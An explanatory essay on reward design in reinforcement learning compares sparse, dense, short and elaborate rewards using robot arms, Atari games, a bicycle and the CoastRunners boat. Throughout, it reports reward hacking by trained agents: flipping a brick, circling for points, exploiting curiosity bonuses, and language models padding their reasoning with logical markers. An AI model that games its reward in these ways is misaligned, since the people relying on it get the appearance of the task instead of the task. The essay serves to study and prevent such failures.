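# Sparse and succinct reward functions in reinforcement learning, and the unwanted behaviour each can produce

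## Sparse, dense, succinct and elaborate reward functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers, without ever being shown the right action. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, robots that catch balls and language models that solve mathematics problems. In every case someone first had to decide what earns a high number, and training then favours any behaviour that earns one, whether or not they intended it.

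If designers reward only final success, the program may never succeed by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from. If they also reward steps along the way, the program may collect those rewards without finishing the task. How much to include in the reward function and how often it should give a reward are separate choices, though people often use the word "sparse" for both.

### A robot, a cup and a table

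In one example task, a robot arm must lift a cup from the floor and put it on a table. The learning program that controls the arm is the agent. Several times a second, it reads the current state (the positions of the arm, cup and table) and picks an action, here a set of motor commands. Its policy is the rule for picking an action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which the reward function computes. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the cup stands on the table or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

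Designers often make later rewards count for less by choosing a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and computing the return as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. Each further step of delay then shrinks a reward by the same proportion. If the robot receives 1 at the moment of success and 0 at every other step, its undiscounted return is 1 whether it succeeds at step 50 or step 500, so the reward gives it no incentive to finish sooner. With γ = 0.99, success at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and success at step 100 about 0.37. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) interprets discounting either as interest on money or as a fixed chance, 1% in this example, that the process stops at each step and gives no further reward.

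The designer also has their own standard for success, the true task measure. For the cup, it might be that a person looks at the table and sees an unbroken cup standing where it should. The reward function is usually a stand-in for that judgement, because a program has to compute it from sensor readings at every step of thousands of attempts. Where the two differ, the agent can earn a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that whether this counts as a failure depends on who is looking. Finding a loophole is a sign that the algorithm works to someone testing it, but a fault in the reward to someone who wants a cup on a table. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, since it may find a loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

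### Two properties and how to measure them

A sparse reward gives the agent new information at only a few moments, often only at the end of an episode. A dense reward distinguishes better from worse behaviour at most steps. A succinct reward function is short to state, with few terms and weights, while an elaborate one has many terms, weights or conditions. Both succinct and elaborate reward functions can be sparse or dense.

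A reward function can be sparse even when every reward is non-zero, as in Mountain Car, a test problem that researchers have used since the 1990s. A car in a valley must reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must first back up the opposite hill and gain speed on the way down. In the usual version, the reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the top, whether it drives forwards, reverses or coasts. Until the car has reached the top once, it cannot use the rewards to tell a good action from a bad one. If the designer stops each attempt after 200 steps, every failed attempt has a return of exactly −200, however close the car came to the top.

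So Mountain Car has a sparse reward, much like a reward of 0 everywhere and 1 at the top, though the two differ slightly in practice. Many learning programs estimate the future return from each state and start all the estimates at zero. A penalty at every step pushes the estimates for visited states below zero, so unvisited states look better and the car heads for them. The penalty therefore encourages exploration, which means trying actions whose value is not yet known, but it does not indicate which way the top is.

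A better rough measure is the number of steps in an untrained agent's episode at which the reward would have been different if the agent had acted better or worse. In Mountain Car, that number is zero. It also helps to compare whole episodes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013) states that the learner must see variation in the reward, because it cannot work out which policy is better if the return is always the same. A reward that arrives once per episode gives an untrained agent much more information if it scores some failures 0.2 and others 0.7 than if it is nearly always zero.

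Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, make the same point with a problem small enough to work out by hand. An agent receives a reward of 0.89 per step in one state and 0.90 per step in another. In either state it can stay or try to switch, and an attempt to switch succeeds one time in twenty. The best policy is to get to the 0.90 state and stay there, but staying and trying to switch earn the same immediate reward, so no single reward favours the right action. Dai and Walter then use potential-based shaping, which gives each state a score and adds the change in score to each reward. They give the 0.89 state a score of 0 and the 0.90 state a score of 0.1. Trying to leave the 0.89 state now earns 0.895 on average, against 0.89 for staying, and trying to leave the 0.90 state earns 0.895, against 0.90 for staying. Shaping leaves every policy's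 long-run average reward unchanged and changes only how much each step's reward reveals about the right action, a property Dai and Walter call informativeness.

Succinctness can be measured by counting the terms, weights and conditions that somebody had to choose, but the count depends on the vocabulary. "The cup stands on the table" is a single condition to a person, but a robot with a camera needs a program, possibly a very long one, to work out whether it holds. Kober and colleagues describe a related problem in robotics, where a reward may be natural in one description of the world while the learning has to run in another, more abstract one. Comparing the lengths of two rewards is fair only when both use the same ready-made measurements.

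### Four rewards for the cup

Since the properties vary separately, there are four combinations, and the cup robot can have a reward of each kind.

| | Succinct | Elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +1 when the cup stands on the table, otherwise 0. Expected fault: the robot never meets the reward, or succeeds by an odd route. | One checklist score at the end of the episode. Expected fault: a missing item, or partial credit for doing nothing. |
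| Dense | Minus the distance from the cup to its place on the table, at every step. Expected fault: the robot gets close and stays there. | A weighted sum of a dozen terms, at every step. Expected fault: one term outweighs the task. |

A robot that gets +1 only for success can wait a long time for its first reward. Suppose an untrained arm puts the cup on the table by accident once in ten thousand attempts. At one attempt a minute, it would get its first informative reward after about a week of continuous running, if it didn't break down first. Kober and colleagues warn that a real robot may meet such a reward so rarely that it never succeeds in its working life. The reward is also the same however the robot succeeds, so an arm that sweeps the plates off the table to make room for the cup still gets the full +1.

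Minus the distance is hardly longer to write, and it distinguishes better states from worse ones as soon as the cup moves. Until the hand first touches the cup, the distance does not change, and the reward is no more useful than the one in Mountain Car. But a cup can be near the goal without being on the way to it. A cup pressed against the underside of the tabletop is a few centimetres from its place, but to get it round the edge and on top, the arm must first move it further away, which lowers the reward. Kober and colleagues describe this fault in a robot that has to bounce a ball on a racket. If the reward includes closeness to the desired height, many of the easily reached solutions simply lift the racket with the ball resting on it. The cup robot's reward has a second weakness. It is negative at every step until the cup reaches its place, so ending an episode early can give a higher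 total. Half a metre away for 200 steps adds up to −100. If knocking the cup out of reach ends the episode, an arm that does so at step 10 receives a total of about −5.

Designers usually write a reward function as a checklist because a shorter description of success left something out. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it. A fuller description would also require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block line up with the blue one, and they note that a designer can easily miss one such criterion.

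Adding criteria can create new problems. Suppose the final score for the cup gives 3 points if the cup is on the table, 3 if it is upright, 2 if it is intact and 2 if nothing else has moved. A robot that never moves leaves the cup upright and intact on the floor, with nothing else disturbed, and scores 7 out of 10. An early attempt that gets the cup onto the table, but on its side and next to a spilled sugar bowl, scores 5. Early training therefore pushes the robot towards keeping still. The designer can fix this by giving the other points only when the cup is on the table, but this adds another condition, and an untrained robot will again almost never earn the reward.

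The weighted sum of a dozen terms is meant to cover all of this at once. It might reward bringing the hand near the cup, closing the grip, lifting, keeping the cup upright and approaching the table, and penalise energy use and jerky movement. Some of these terms have nothing to do with making learning easier. Kober and colleagues mention a table tennis robot for which a very hard shot scores well but is likely to damage the arm, so the designer needs a term for wear. Other terms are shaping rewards, which are given for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. The weights are hard to choose. If the robot gets 0.1 for each step in which it holds the cup and 5 for putting it down on the table, which ends the episode, then putting it down at step 50 brings a return of 10, while holding it until time runs out at step 200 brings 20. A larger bonus for putting the cup down fixes this,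 but it also shifts the balance among the other terms, and with a dozen terms it is hard to foresee which behaviour will then score highest.

### Why designers want a short reward

The standard textbook advice is that the reward should specify what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces, since otherwise it may learn to capture pieces and lose. Knowledge about how to do the task belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each state is.

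A second argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out some of the field's first methods, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a policy for the arm has to cover every position of every joint, and it may be useless once somebody moves the table. The reward function "the cup stands on the table" fits on one line and would still apply in another room.

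Ng and Russell were comparing reward functions with policies, and even a reward of a dozen terms is far shorter than a policy. People sometimes stretch the sentence into a case for short rewards. Ng and Russell also did not report the claim as a finding. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list it as a presupposition of the field, which seems right. Even if a short reward defines a task well, an agent may not be able to learn the task from it.

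### The cost of a short reward

Kober and colleagues describe a trade-off between the complexity of the reward function and the complexity of the learning problem. A reward that is simple to write leaves the agent to discover how to earn it. To make that easier, the designer has to work out part of the solution and write it into the reward.

Their main example is a robot that Kober and Peters taught to play ball-in-a-cup. The robot holds a small cup with a ball hanging from it on a 40-centimetre string, and must swing the ball up and catch it. The obvious reward is 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, but then a near miss earns no more than a wide one, so a beginner can't tell whether it is getting closer. Kober and Peters first tried a reward based only on the smallest distance between ball and cup during the attempt. The learning algorithm exploited this by hitting the cup with the ball from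 below or from the side, which is easier than catching the ball and still brings it very near the cup.

The final reward is zero except at the instant when the ball passes the level of the rim on its way down. At that instant it equals exp(−100d²), where d is the horizontal distance between the ball and the cup. If d is in metres, a dead-centre catch receives a reward of 1, a ball five centimetres off receives about 0.78, and one ten centimetres off receives about 0.37. Hitting the cup from below is no longer rewarded. Unlike the plain distance, this formula accounts for the fact that a ball can enter a cup only from above.

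That fix brought back the wait for a reward. If the ball never rises above the rim, the reward is zero, and a robot learning from scratch might never get it that high. So a person moved the robot's arm through the motion, and the robot began from a recording of it. Its imitation missed the cup by several centimetres, but after about 75 rounds of learning the ball went in regularly. The designers had put part of their knowledge of the task into the reward and the rest into the starting policy, which is where the textbooks recommend putting it.

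All three rewards effectively give one informative number per attempt, so they are equally frequent. They differ in how finely they grade failures and in which failures they score highly. The plain distance reward was short and easy to learn from, but it scored a hit on the underside of the cup almost as highly as a catch.

### Less to exploit, or less to check

For language models, the same choice is between rewarding a correct final answer (an outcome reward) and rewarding the steps that lead to it (a process reward). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give arguments for each in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

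Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are simple to specify and leave room for solutions nobody prescribed, such as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. They also argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer "fewer degrees of freedom". Each shaping term added to a reward gives the agent one more thing to exploit. For example, a language model rewarded for careful reasoning may learn to add transition words and logical markers without doing the reasoning.

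Yang and colleagues point out that sparse rewards can leave a model right for the wrong reasons, because a correct answer earns the full reward even when the steps before it are nonsense. They think this harms both safety and explainability. Step-by-step rewards can keep the reasoning in line with the goal, but experts have to design them and annotate the steps.

Both positions can be true because they concern different parts of the agent's behaviour. A reward for the result alone leaves few loopholes in what it measures, but it does not constrain anything else the agent does. How much that matters depends on the true task measure. In Go, the designer only wants the agent to win, so it does not matter if the agent wins for strange reasons. With the cup robot, the designer also cared about the plates, and with a language model, people may rely on the reasoning as well as the answer.

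A reward's degrees of freedom depend on its length, but Yang and colleagues attribute them to its frequency. The cup robot's checklist gives reward once and has many parts to exploit, while minus the distance gives reward at every step and has only one part. Even a single part can be enough, as the flipped Lego block shows. Length and frequency are easy to confuse because a designer who shapes a reward by adding hints usually makes it both longer and more frequent. If an agent trained on +1 for success behaves well and one trained on a dozen terms at every step does not, either property could be the cause. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the task fixed and change one property at a time, for instance by adding up the same dozen terms and giving the total once, at the end of the episode.

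## A video game and a robot arm that almost never succeed by chance

When an agent is rewarded only for success, the time it takes to earn its first reward depends mainly on how many things have to go right in a row.

Suppose an agent has four actions to choose from at each step and must make ten correct choices in a row to earn a reward. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million tries (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). With a second reward after the fifth correct choice, the agent needs about 4⁵ = 1,024 tries to find that reward and, once it has learned to repeat those five choices, about another 1,024 to find the final one. The extra reward shortens the search from about a million tries to about two thousand. In a task of twenty choices, finding a single final reward takes about a trillion tries, while a reward after every fifth choice reduces that to about four thousand.

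These figures exaggerate the difficulty of most real tasks, where many different sequences of actions succeed and one wrong step is rarely fatal. They also depend on the halfway reward being on the way to the goal. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) uses a toy problem in which the arithmetic holds. An agent walks along a cliff of N states. At each state, one action takes it a step forward and the other drops it off the edge, so it has to start again. The only reward is at the far end, which takes on the order of 2ᴺ random steps to reach.

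Salimans and Chen keep this reward but change where the agent starts. They first place it one step from the end. Once it reliably takes that step, they move it two steps from the end, and so on back to the beginning. Training time then grows with N² instead of 2ᴺ, so a cliff of 20 states takes on the order of hundreds of steps instead of a million. A designer who can start the agent anywhere can therefore shorten training without changing the reward.

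### What earns points in Montezuma's Revenge

The standard example of a task with a sparse reward is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s game for the Atari 2600 console. The player explores a pyramid of rooms, collecting keys, diamonds and other items while avoiding traps and enemies. Researchers normally use the game's own score as the reward, so they don't have to design one.

The player earns the first points by collecting a key in the first room. According to Salimans and Chen, the player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder to get it. The chance of doing all five at random is the product of the five separate chances, so if each were one in ten, it would be one in a hundred thousand. In the real game, random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps.

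DeepMind showed in 2015 that one learning method, DQN, could master many Atari games. But DQN scored 0 on this one after 200 million frames of training, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Go-Explore* (2019) lists 4,753 points for an average human, 34,900 for an expert and 1,219,200 for the world record.

DQN probably did come across a reward. Atari agents typically choose one action every four frames, so 200 million frames contain 50 million choices, and a random player would find the key about a hundred times in that many. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent leaves the first room every few million steps, and that the early results were "not necessarily a failure of exploration". By 2018, several agents without any special exploration method were reliably averaging about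 2,500 points. A sparse reward can therefore hold up learning even after the agent has found it, because a hundred successes among fifty million choices can easily have little effect on what the agent learns.

The score can also lead an agent the wrong way. The agent in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* found a reward in a dead end and kept getting stuck there for several episodes. The keys pose a harder problem, because the first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did this.

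### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to add a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent then trains on the sum of the game's points and the bonus. In the simplest version, the program counts the agent's visits to each state and gives a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Counting fails when nearly every screen differs slightly from every earlier one, so researchers estimate familiarity instead. In 2016, a version of DQN trained with a bonus based on such an estimate got through 15 rooms and reached a best score of 6,600.

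Burda and colleagues estimated familiarity with two neural networks, a method they called random network distillation. The first network has fixed random weights and converts each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. Its error is larger for new screens than for familiar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

With the bonus, their agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm, PPO, without it. One longer run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. Agents trained only on the bonus, not the score, still found more than half the rooms. The bonus did not help on Pitfall!, another Atari game with very rare rewards, where agents with and without it failed to find any positive reward.

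A novelty bonus makes a sparse reward dense by adding a single term that contains no knowledge of the task. The bonus for climbing the first ladder also shrinks as the agent gets used to it, whereas the agent could collect a permanent reward for the same climb a million times.

### Televisions, skulls and endless rallies

If the bonus is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next, a television showing random noise is a permanent source of reward, because the agent can never learn to predict the noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built such a television to test its effect.

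Their agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and received +1 for reaching the goal in the room furthest from its start. With that reward alone, it never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

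*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to the first work on artificial curiosity in 1991. An early remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, since noise never gets easier to predict. A later one was to predict only the features of the scene that the agent can affect. That works for a television that flickers by itself, but fails when the agent holds the remote control. Random network distillation avoids the problem because the numbers to predict depend only on the current screen, so there is always a right answer to learn.

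The problem also occurs in games without a television. Researchers often make Atari games repeat the player's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. In the random network distillation experiments, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent whose bonus was its error in predicting the next screen. It kept moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Because of the random repeats, it could not reliably predict whether its next step would cross the boundary, so its bonus there stayed high. It averaged 400 points, far fewer than the agent with no bonus.

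Their main agent developed a different habit, which they called "dancing with skulls". Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept putting itself in danger. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus for them high.

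The researchers also anticipated one exploit. They let the novelty bonus carry over from one game to the next so that the agent would not become too cautious to try risky moves. If points had also carried over, the agent could have collected an early reward, deliberately ended the game and started again, repeating this forever. They therefore counted points only until the end of each game.

In the large-scale curiosity study, agents driven only by curiosity scored higher than random play in most Atari games, probably because designers put new sights where they want the player to go. In Breakout, for instance, hitting bricks earns points and also produces new patterns of bricks. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, it learned to keep the ball in play instead of trying to win, and the rallies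 grew so long that the Atari emulator broke down and began cycling through random background colours.

### Going back before exploring

In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues left the game's score as it was and changed how the agent explores. They thought earlier agents lost track of promising places they had already reached, and kept taking random actions on the way back, which often killed them before they arrived.

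Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping together screens that look alike at low resolution. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it by loading a saved copy of the game, takes up to 100 mostly random actions and adds any new states to the archive. This has much the same effect as the halfway reward in the example with four actions. After five correct choices, the agent can return to that point and guess only the next five, and nobody has to work out the halfway point in advance. The result is a fixed list of moves that any small disturbance would ruin, so a second stage trains an ordinary policy. It uses the moves as a demonstration and starts the agent near the end of the demonstration, as Salimans and Chen did.

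Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 11,618 for the best earlier method tested under the same rules. When Ecoffet and colleagues grouped states by room, position, level and keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record. On Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under those rules, Go-Explore averaged 6,954 without this knowledge of the game and 102,571 with it. The highest scores still required the designers to supply knowledge of the game, but they put it into the description of states and did not change the reward.

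Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Adding a novelty bonus, which included a reward for touching the object, did not help either, and the arm never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore quickly found ways to put the object on each shelf, and 198 of its 200 training runs ended with a reliable policy.

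Some of the solutions it found placed the object gently on the shelf and others threw it there, and both earned the same reward. Ecoffet and colleagues also added a second term to this very short reward, a penalty of −1 for taking the object off the shelf again, to make sure the arm learned to leave it there.

### Four rewards for stacking one brick

A simulator can easily load a saved state, but a physical robot usually can't, so roboticists have often changed the reward instead. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within seven and a half seconds. They used four rewards, each of which added something to the one before.

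| Reward | What the arm receives | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stack only | 1 when the bricks are stacked | Nothing |
| Grasp | Also 0.25 when the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | Also 0.125 when the fingers are close to the first brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Fully shaped | Also amounts that rise smoothly as the fingers near the brick and as the held brick nears its place | The whole task |

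The two intermediate rewards helped only with the part of the task they covered. An arm that could hold a brick still had to carry it to the other brick, line it up and press it down, and random movements almost never did all of that. To learn this last part, the arm needed a reward that rose smoothly as the held brick approached its place.

This comparison keeps the task fixed but does not separate the effect of a reward's length from the effect of how often it changes, because the fully shaped reward is both the longest of the four and the only one that changes at most steps. In a second experiment, Popov and colleagues started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. Arms trained with the stack-only reward still learned nothing, but some trained with the grasp reward now learned the whole task. They then started episodes at random points along successful attempts, and every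 arm learned to stack from the stack-only reward within a million steps of experience. The stack-only reward had therefore described the task well enough, but the arm had lacked a way to reach the rewarded state from the earlier starting points. However, the new starting points came from a controller that could already do the task, so the task first had to be solved by other means.

### The arm that turned the brick over

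The flipped Lego brick comes from this work. Krakovna and colleagues treat the height of the brick's bottom face as a bad description of the final outcome the designers wanted.

Popov and colleagues describe the same behaviour but give a different cause. They list the flip among the failures they met while designing the intermediate rewards, and attribute it to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". They meant this reward to detect lifting, assuming that a brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. If the program measures height at the brick's underside, turning the brick over raises that point without any lifting. By their account, the mistake was in a hint about how to do the task, not in the reward for stacked bricks.

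This makes the flipped brick a better example of the risks of shaping than of the risks of a sparse reward. It is not evidence against long rewards in general, because the mistake was in a single measurement, the height of the brick. Popov and colleagues also trained arms on grasping alone, with a single reward of 1 for a raised brick. If they had measured the height at the same wrong point in that task, an arm could have exploited a reward that was both short and sparse.

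They report two other failures from the same design process. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Each term made sense by itself, but the arm's reward had to drop before it could get from one to the next.

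### Learning from a miss

Another way to deal with a sparse reward is to learn more from failed attempts. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to move objects to a target that changed each episode. The arm received a reward of −1 at every step until the object was within a small distance of the target, and 0 once it was there.

Suppose the target is on the left of the table and the arm pushes the box to the right. The episode fails, with a reward of −1 at every step, but the same movements would have succeeded if the target had been where the box ended up. Hindsight Experience Replay stores the episode twice, once with the original target and once with the box's final position as the target, and recalculates the second copy's rewards with the same rule. The agent takes the target as one of its inputs, so what it learns about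 reaching that position helps it reach the original target.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the idea on a puzzle. The agent sees a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, and flips one at a time to match a target row. Its reward is −1 after each flip until every bit matches. DQN alone solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits (8,192 possible arrangements), but with hindsight it solved the puzzle with 50 bits (about a quadrillion). A novelty bonus would help little here, because the agent could keep finding new arrangements almost indefinitely.

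They then gave the arm three tasks: pushing a box, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The standard learning algorithm, DDPG, solved none of them from the sparse reward. It made some progress on sliding with a novelty bonus, and it solved all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight. For the lifting task, they also started half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. This helped because an arm that never lifts the box never produces a failed attempt in which the box ends up in the air. They later found these starts unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

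Andrychowicz and colleagues next replaced the sparse reward with several based on distance. Some penalised the object's distance from the target, or the square of that distance, and others rewarded the reduction in distance at each step, a form close to potential-based shaping. DDPG failed on all three tasks with each of these rewards, with or without hindsight. Rescaling the distances did not help, nor did adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object.

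"Hindsight Experience Replay" suggests two reasons why rewards based on distance failed. First, the agent was maximising something different from the measure of success, which depended only on whether the object was close enough to the goal at the end. Second, distance rewards penalise clumsy attempts, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

For example, suppose the box is 20 cm from the target and the reward is minus the squared distance in metres. Leaving the box alone gives a reward of −0.04 per step. An untrained arm is as likely to push the box 10 cm further away as 10 cm closer, which gives −0.09 or −0.01 per step, or −0.05 on average, so the arm does better by keeping still. Under the sparse reward, an unsuccessful push earns no less than doing nothing, and a lucky one can earn more.

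This result is a useful warning because distance rewards, which are short and dense, seem the natural fix for a sparse reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple forms they tried. They add that successful work on hard manipulation tasks without demonstrations had usually relied on more complicated rewards, citing Popov and colleagues as an example. The two papers use different tasks and algorithms, so their results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a shaped reward may have to be quite elaborate before it beats a sparse one.

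### A hundred demonstrations

Hindsight does not help an arm that never picks anything up. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) repeated the lifting task but never started an episode with the box already in the gripper, and hindsight alone always failed. They therefore recorded 100 demonstrations by a person controlling the simulated arm in virtual reality, and used these to teach the arm to build towers of up to six blocks.

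The arm learned from its own attempts, with hindsight, and from recorded demonstrations. Training also pushed it to copy the demonstrator, but only where it estimated that the demonstrator's action was better than the one it would have chosen. This let it improve on demonstrations that were far from perfect. In some experiments, episodes also began from states in the middle of a demonstration.

Nair and colleagues used two rewards. The sparse reward depended only on whether every block was in place. The "step" reward was the number of blocks in place minus one, so it changed each time a block was put in place or fell. The first block started in position, so a tower of four took three moves. The table gives the success rates.

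| Blocks in the tower | Reward | Ordinary starts | Some starts from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sparse | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | Sparse | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | Sparse | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | Step | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | Step | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | Step | 4% | 32% |

With three blocks, copying the demonstrations without reinforcement learning succeeded 1% of the time, and hindsight without demonstrations never succeeded, so the arm needed both demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The four-block tower is the most useful case because the reward changed while the task stayed the same. With ordinary starts, the step reward raised success from 1% to 91%. The results for four and five blocks come from only two runs per method, and those for six blocks from one, so the smaller differences may be chance.

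When Nair and colleagues used the step reward without the push to copy the demonstrator, the arm added one block to the tower and then stopped. With two blocks in place, it was receiving 1 at every step. A third block would have raised that to 2, but knocking the second one off would have reduced it to 0. If those are the only two outcomes, trying raises the arm's expected reward only when it succeeds more than half the time, and an arm early in training does not. Under the sparse reward, an unfinished tower earns no more than a fallen one, so the arm loses nothing by trying. The push to copy the demonstrator got the arm past this point. On taller towers, starting some episodes further along also helped it do so, because it regularly received higher rewards there.

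These experiments are all several years old, and learning algorithms have improved since, but hindsight is still used. *GCHR* (2025), a method for training agents to reach goals from less experience, starts from the same relabelling. It takes the new goals from states that the agent reached later in the same attempt, which also worked best for Andrychowicz and colleagues. *GCHR* describes the result as a "dense learning signal", although relabelling only adds successes to the training data and leaves the reward function as sparse as before. The technique suits tasks in which a failure at one goal is a success at another, such as moving a box to a chosen place, but not tasks such as winning at chess.

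## A bicycle and a racing boat that learned to go in circles

Hindsight and easier starting points help an agent learn from a sparse reward without changing the reward. More often, designers add shaping rewards for behaviour that seems to lead towards the goal. Two well-known agents, one riding a simulated bicycle and the other steering a boat in a video game, learned to go in circles instead of reaching the end of the course. The bicycle's designers had carelessly added a shaping reward to a sound reward function. A theorem from 1999 shows how to add shaping rewards safely and would have helped them. It would not have helped with the boat, because the boat's reward left out finishing the race altogether.

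### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent had to learn both at once, and a rider that can barely stay upright is unlikely to reach a distant goal by chance. They therefore rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent kept riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. It earned the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the way back.

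Later accounts often say the bicycle circled the goal, as Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) do in *ELLA*. But a bicycle riding in a circle centred exactly on the goal would never get closer to it, so it would earn no reward for making progress.

Suppose the bicycle starts ten steps from the goal and gets a reward of 10 for arriving, which ends the episode. The hint adds 1 for each step closer and subtracts nothing for each step away. A lap of ten steps takes the bicycle five steps closer and then five steps back. The table gives the undiscounted totals, with a corrected hint in the last row.

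| Reward | Straight ride to the goal | One lap | 1,000 steps of circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for arriving | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Also +1 for each step closer | 20 | 5 | 500 |
| Also −1 for each step away | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With the careless hint, a circling bicycle has earned more by the end of its fifth lap than it could by arriving. Discounting does not solve the problem. With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 51 and the straight ride about 19. If the designer raised the arrival reward to 50, the straight ride would be worth about 55, which is more than circling. But if they then changed γ to 0.999, circling would be worth about 500.

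Penalising time may not be enough either. In Klassen's version, the agent loses 1 point for every ordinary step, gains an extra 3 for a step in the right direction, and gets 100 for arriving. A step forward followed by a step back still gives a net gain of 1 point, so without discounting the agent can earn more than 100 by going back and forth for long enough.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues rebuilt the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and earned a reward only at the bottom right. In one version, it also received 1 as a hint for every move right or down. They ran each version 50 times, with 100 episodes per run and up to 10,000 steps per episode. The agent with the hint got worse as training went on, because it had found a loop that let it keep collecting the extra reward.

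They gave a similar hint in a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, where it did much less harm. The hint was a small reward for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. An agent that goes round in a loop to collect this reward also keeps the pole up, which is the task. The hint still changed which policy was best, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would never have earned the reward.

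### The boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

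The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

The CoastRunners reward was simple, since the game supplied a single number and the researchers had no terms or weights to choose. It was also not sparse. The agent met targets often enough to learn from them, whereas the ready-made score in Montezuma's Revenge gave agents too little to learn from. The CoastRunners agent learned to earn points very well, but the points did not measure what the researchers wanted it to do.

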